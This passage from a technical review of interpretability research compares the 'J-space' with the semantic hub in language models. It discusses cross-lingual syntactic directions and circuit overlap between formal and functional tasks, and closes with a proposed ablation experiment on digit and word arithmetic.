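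The main results also come from Anthropic's closed models. The researchers have released their code, and *J-Space*, a Hugging Face post, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Why the J-space is not the semantic hub

These results come from ablating the J-space, which is different from the semantic hub, although both lie mainly in the middle layers and are supposed to serve many tasks. The hub is defined by similarity between formats. The J-space consists of directions that make particular words more likely later on, whether or not different formats share those directions.

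Some information about meaning lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for past tense and removed the probe's J-space component. Past-tense sentences still moved the probe by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" remained far down the lens's ranking. If this probe also worked on Spanish sentences, tense would be part of a shared representation that the J-space ablation leaves largely intact.

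The J-space and the hub overlap. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer. Swapping these English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Wu and colleagues similarly used English directions to change output in other formats. The Chinese result is a single example, though, and the J-space may be only the part of the hub that is easiest to put into words.

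If a task fails when the J-space is ablated, it probably needs a shared representation, unless the ablation caused more general damage. A task that still works could depend on the more than 90% of the state's variance that lies outside the J-space.

### Sharing that is not about meaning

Formats can also share a mechanism that has little to do with what a sentence means. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied grammar in fifteen languages and four models with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters. They used pairs such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and trained a single direction a, of length 1, that controls the choice of verb. The intervention is

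h(new) = h("man") + [ h("men") · a − h("man") · a ] a

The intervention changes the model's state only along the direction a. If a direction learned from English sentences also makes the model choose "sono" (are) over "è" (is) in Italian, the two languages must share part of the mechanism.

The directions worked significantly better across languages than in two kinds of control, one with unrelated words as the answers and one with a different grammatical construction. This held for verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and sentences like "I know what she saw", where "what" replaces the object that would normally follow the verb. The researchers tested only seven of the fifteen languages on all three constructions, because not every language has all of them.

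Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The amount of training data in a language had little consistent effect, though the researchers could check this in only one model. The directions also worked when the answers were words not used in training, which suggests that they did not just encode translations of the particular words in the test sentences.

Number and gender both carry meaning, since "men" refers to more than one person and "she" usually refers to a woman. The construction with "what" is a clearer non-semantic case, because whether an object should follow "saw" depends on the structure of the sentence. Transfer on this construction suggests that a component can serve several languages without using a shared representation of meaning. Finding the same component in two formats is therefore not enough to show that a task goes through a semantic hub.

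In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether grammar and other abilities use separate mechanisms. They compared circuits for five formal tasks, which require getting the language itself right (such as verb agreement), with circuits for five functional tasks, which require using language to reason or recall something (such as recalling capitals and tracking objects in boxes). In each of five models, they searched for the smallest set of edges that kept at least 85% of performance on each task.

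| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The two groups of tasks show almost no division when measured by overlap and a modest one when measured by faithfulness. The division became clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or single neurons. They conclude that formal tasks have something in common, but that models have no single language region like the one some neuroscientists propose for the brain.

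They also added a task with simple sums in digits, in Llama-3 8B, and a task that required models to repeat a random token. Neither task's circuit closely resembled that of any other task. The circuit for sums didn't overlap especially strongly even with the circuit for deciding which years come after a given year, although both tasks involve the size of numbers.

Most of the connections the circuits shared were between MLP blocks, spread over the full depth of the model. Every MLP block belonged to every circuit. But removing the connections common to all tasks only lowered the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10, so those connections don't explain all of the sharing.

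These results make it unlikely that one central mechanism performs every task. They aren't evidence against a hub that supplies information in a common format, because two circuits can read the same representation through different edges. In addition, the comparison for sums used only digits.

### Is the hub irrelevant to narrow tasks?

There is a good case that narrow tasks bypass shared semantic representations. Information about each number's size and digits is available after the first MLP block. Models can also copy nonsense without the heads that carry meanings, and they can break lines without a count in the J-space. Swapping number words in the J-space at normal strength never gave the intended answer.

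A bypass would also be useful. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think about citrus fruits and do mental arithmetic while copying a sentence. At tokens where either the fruits or the computed answer appeared in the lens, the other also appeared 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate prompts. If the shared space has limited capacity, keeping routine calculations out of it would leave room for other content. On this view, the similar states for "5" and "five" are a by-product of training that isn't needed for the sum, and the hub matters only when the result has to be used elsewhere.

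The best reply is that most of this evidence concerns the J-space or the final answer, not the form in which the numbers enter the calculation. The neurons that add digits also add months, and the heads that combine the numbers occur late enough that they could copy a shared representation. A model that had learned this shared route would gain little from a separate one for digits, even if adding digits alone doesn't require a shared representation.

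The deciding experiment would be an ablation at the positions of the numbers, in the layers just before the heads copy them. A researcher would first find the directions that "44" and "forty-four" have in common, using ordinary sentences and not sums. She would then set the state along those directions to its average over many numbers, leave the rest of the state alone, and prevent later layers from restoring what she removed. Three kinds of prompt would give different results under the two views:

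| Prompt | If digit sums bypass the hub | If digit sums need the hub |
|---|---|---|
| "44 + 22 =" | Still correct | Fails |
| "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" | Fails, if number words depend on the hub | Fails |
| "44 and" in a list to be copied exactly | Still correct | Still correct |

The word sums test whether the ablation removed something the model uses, and the copying task tests whether it destroyed the digits themselves. If the word sums survived as well, the researcher would probably have missed part of the shared representation. She should also try replacing the shared part with the one from another number, because the country questions suggest that removal and replacement can give different results.

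Of the experiments described here, the J-space ablation by Gurnee and colleagues comes closest to settling the question, but it does not settle it. The ablation removed directions linked to words rather than directions shared by two formats, and its fourteen tasks did not include a bare sum of two numbers written in digits and in words.
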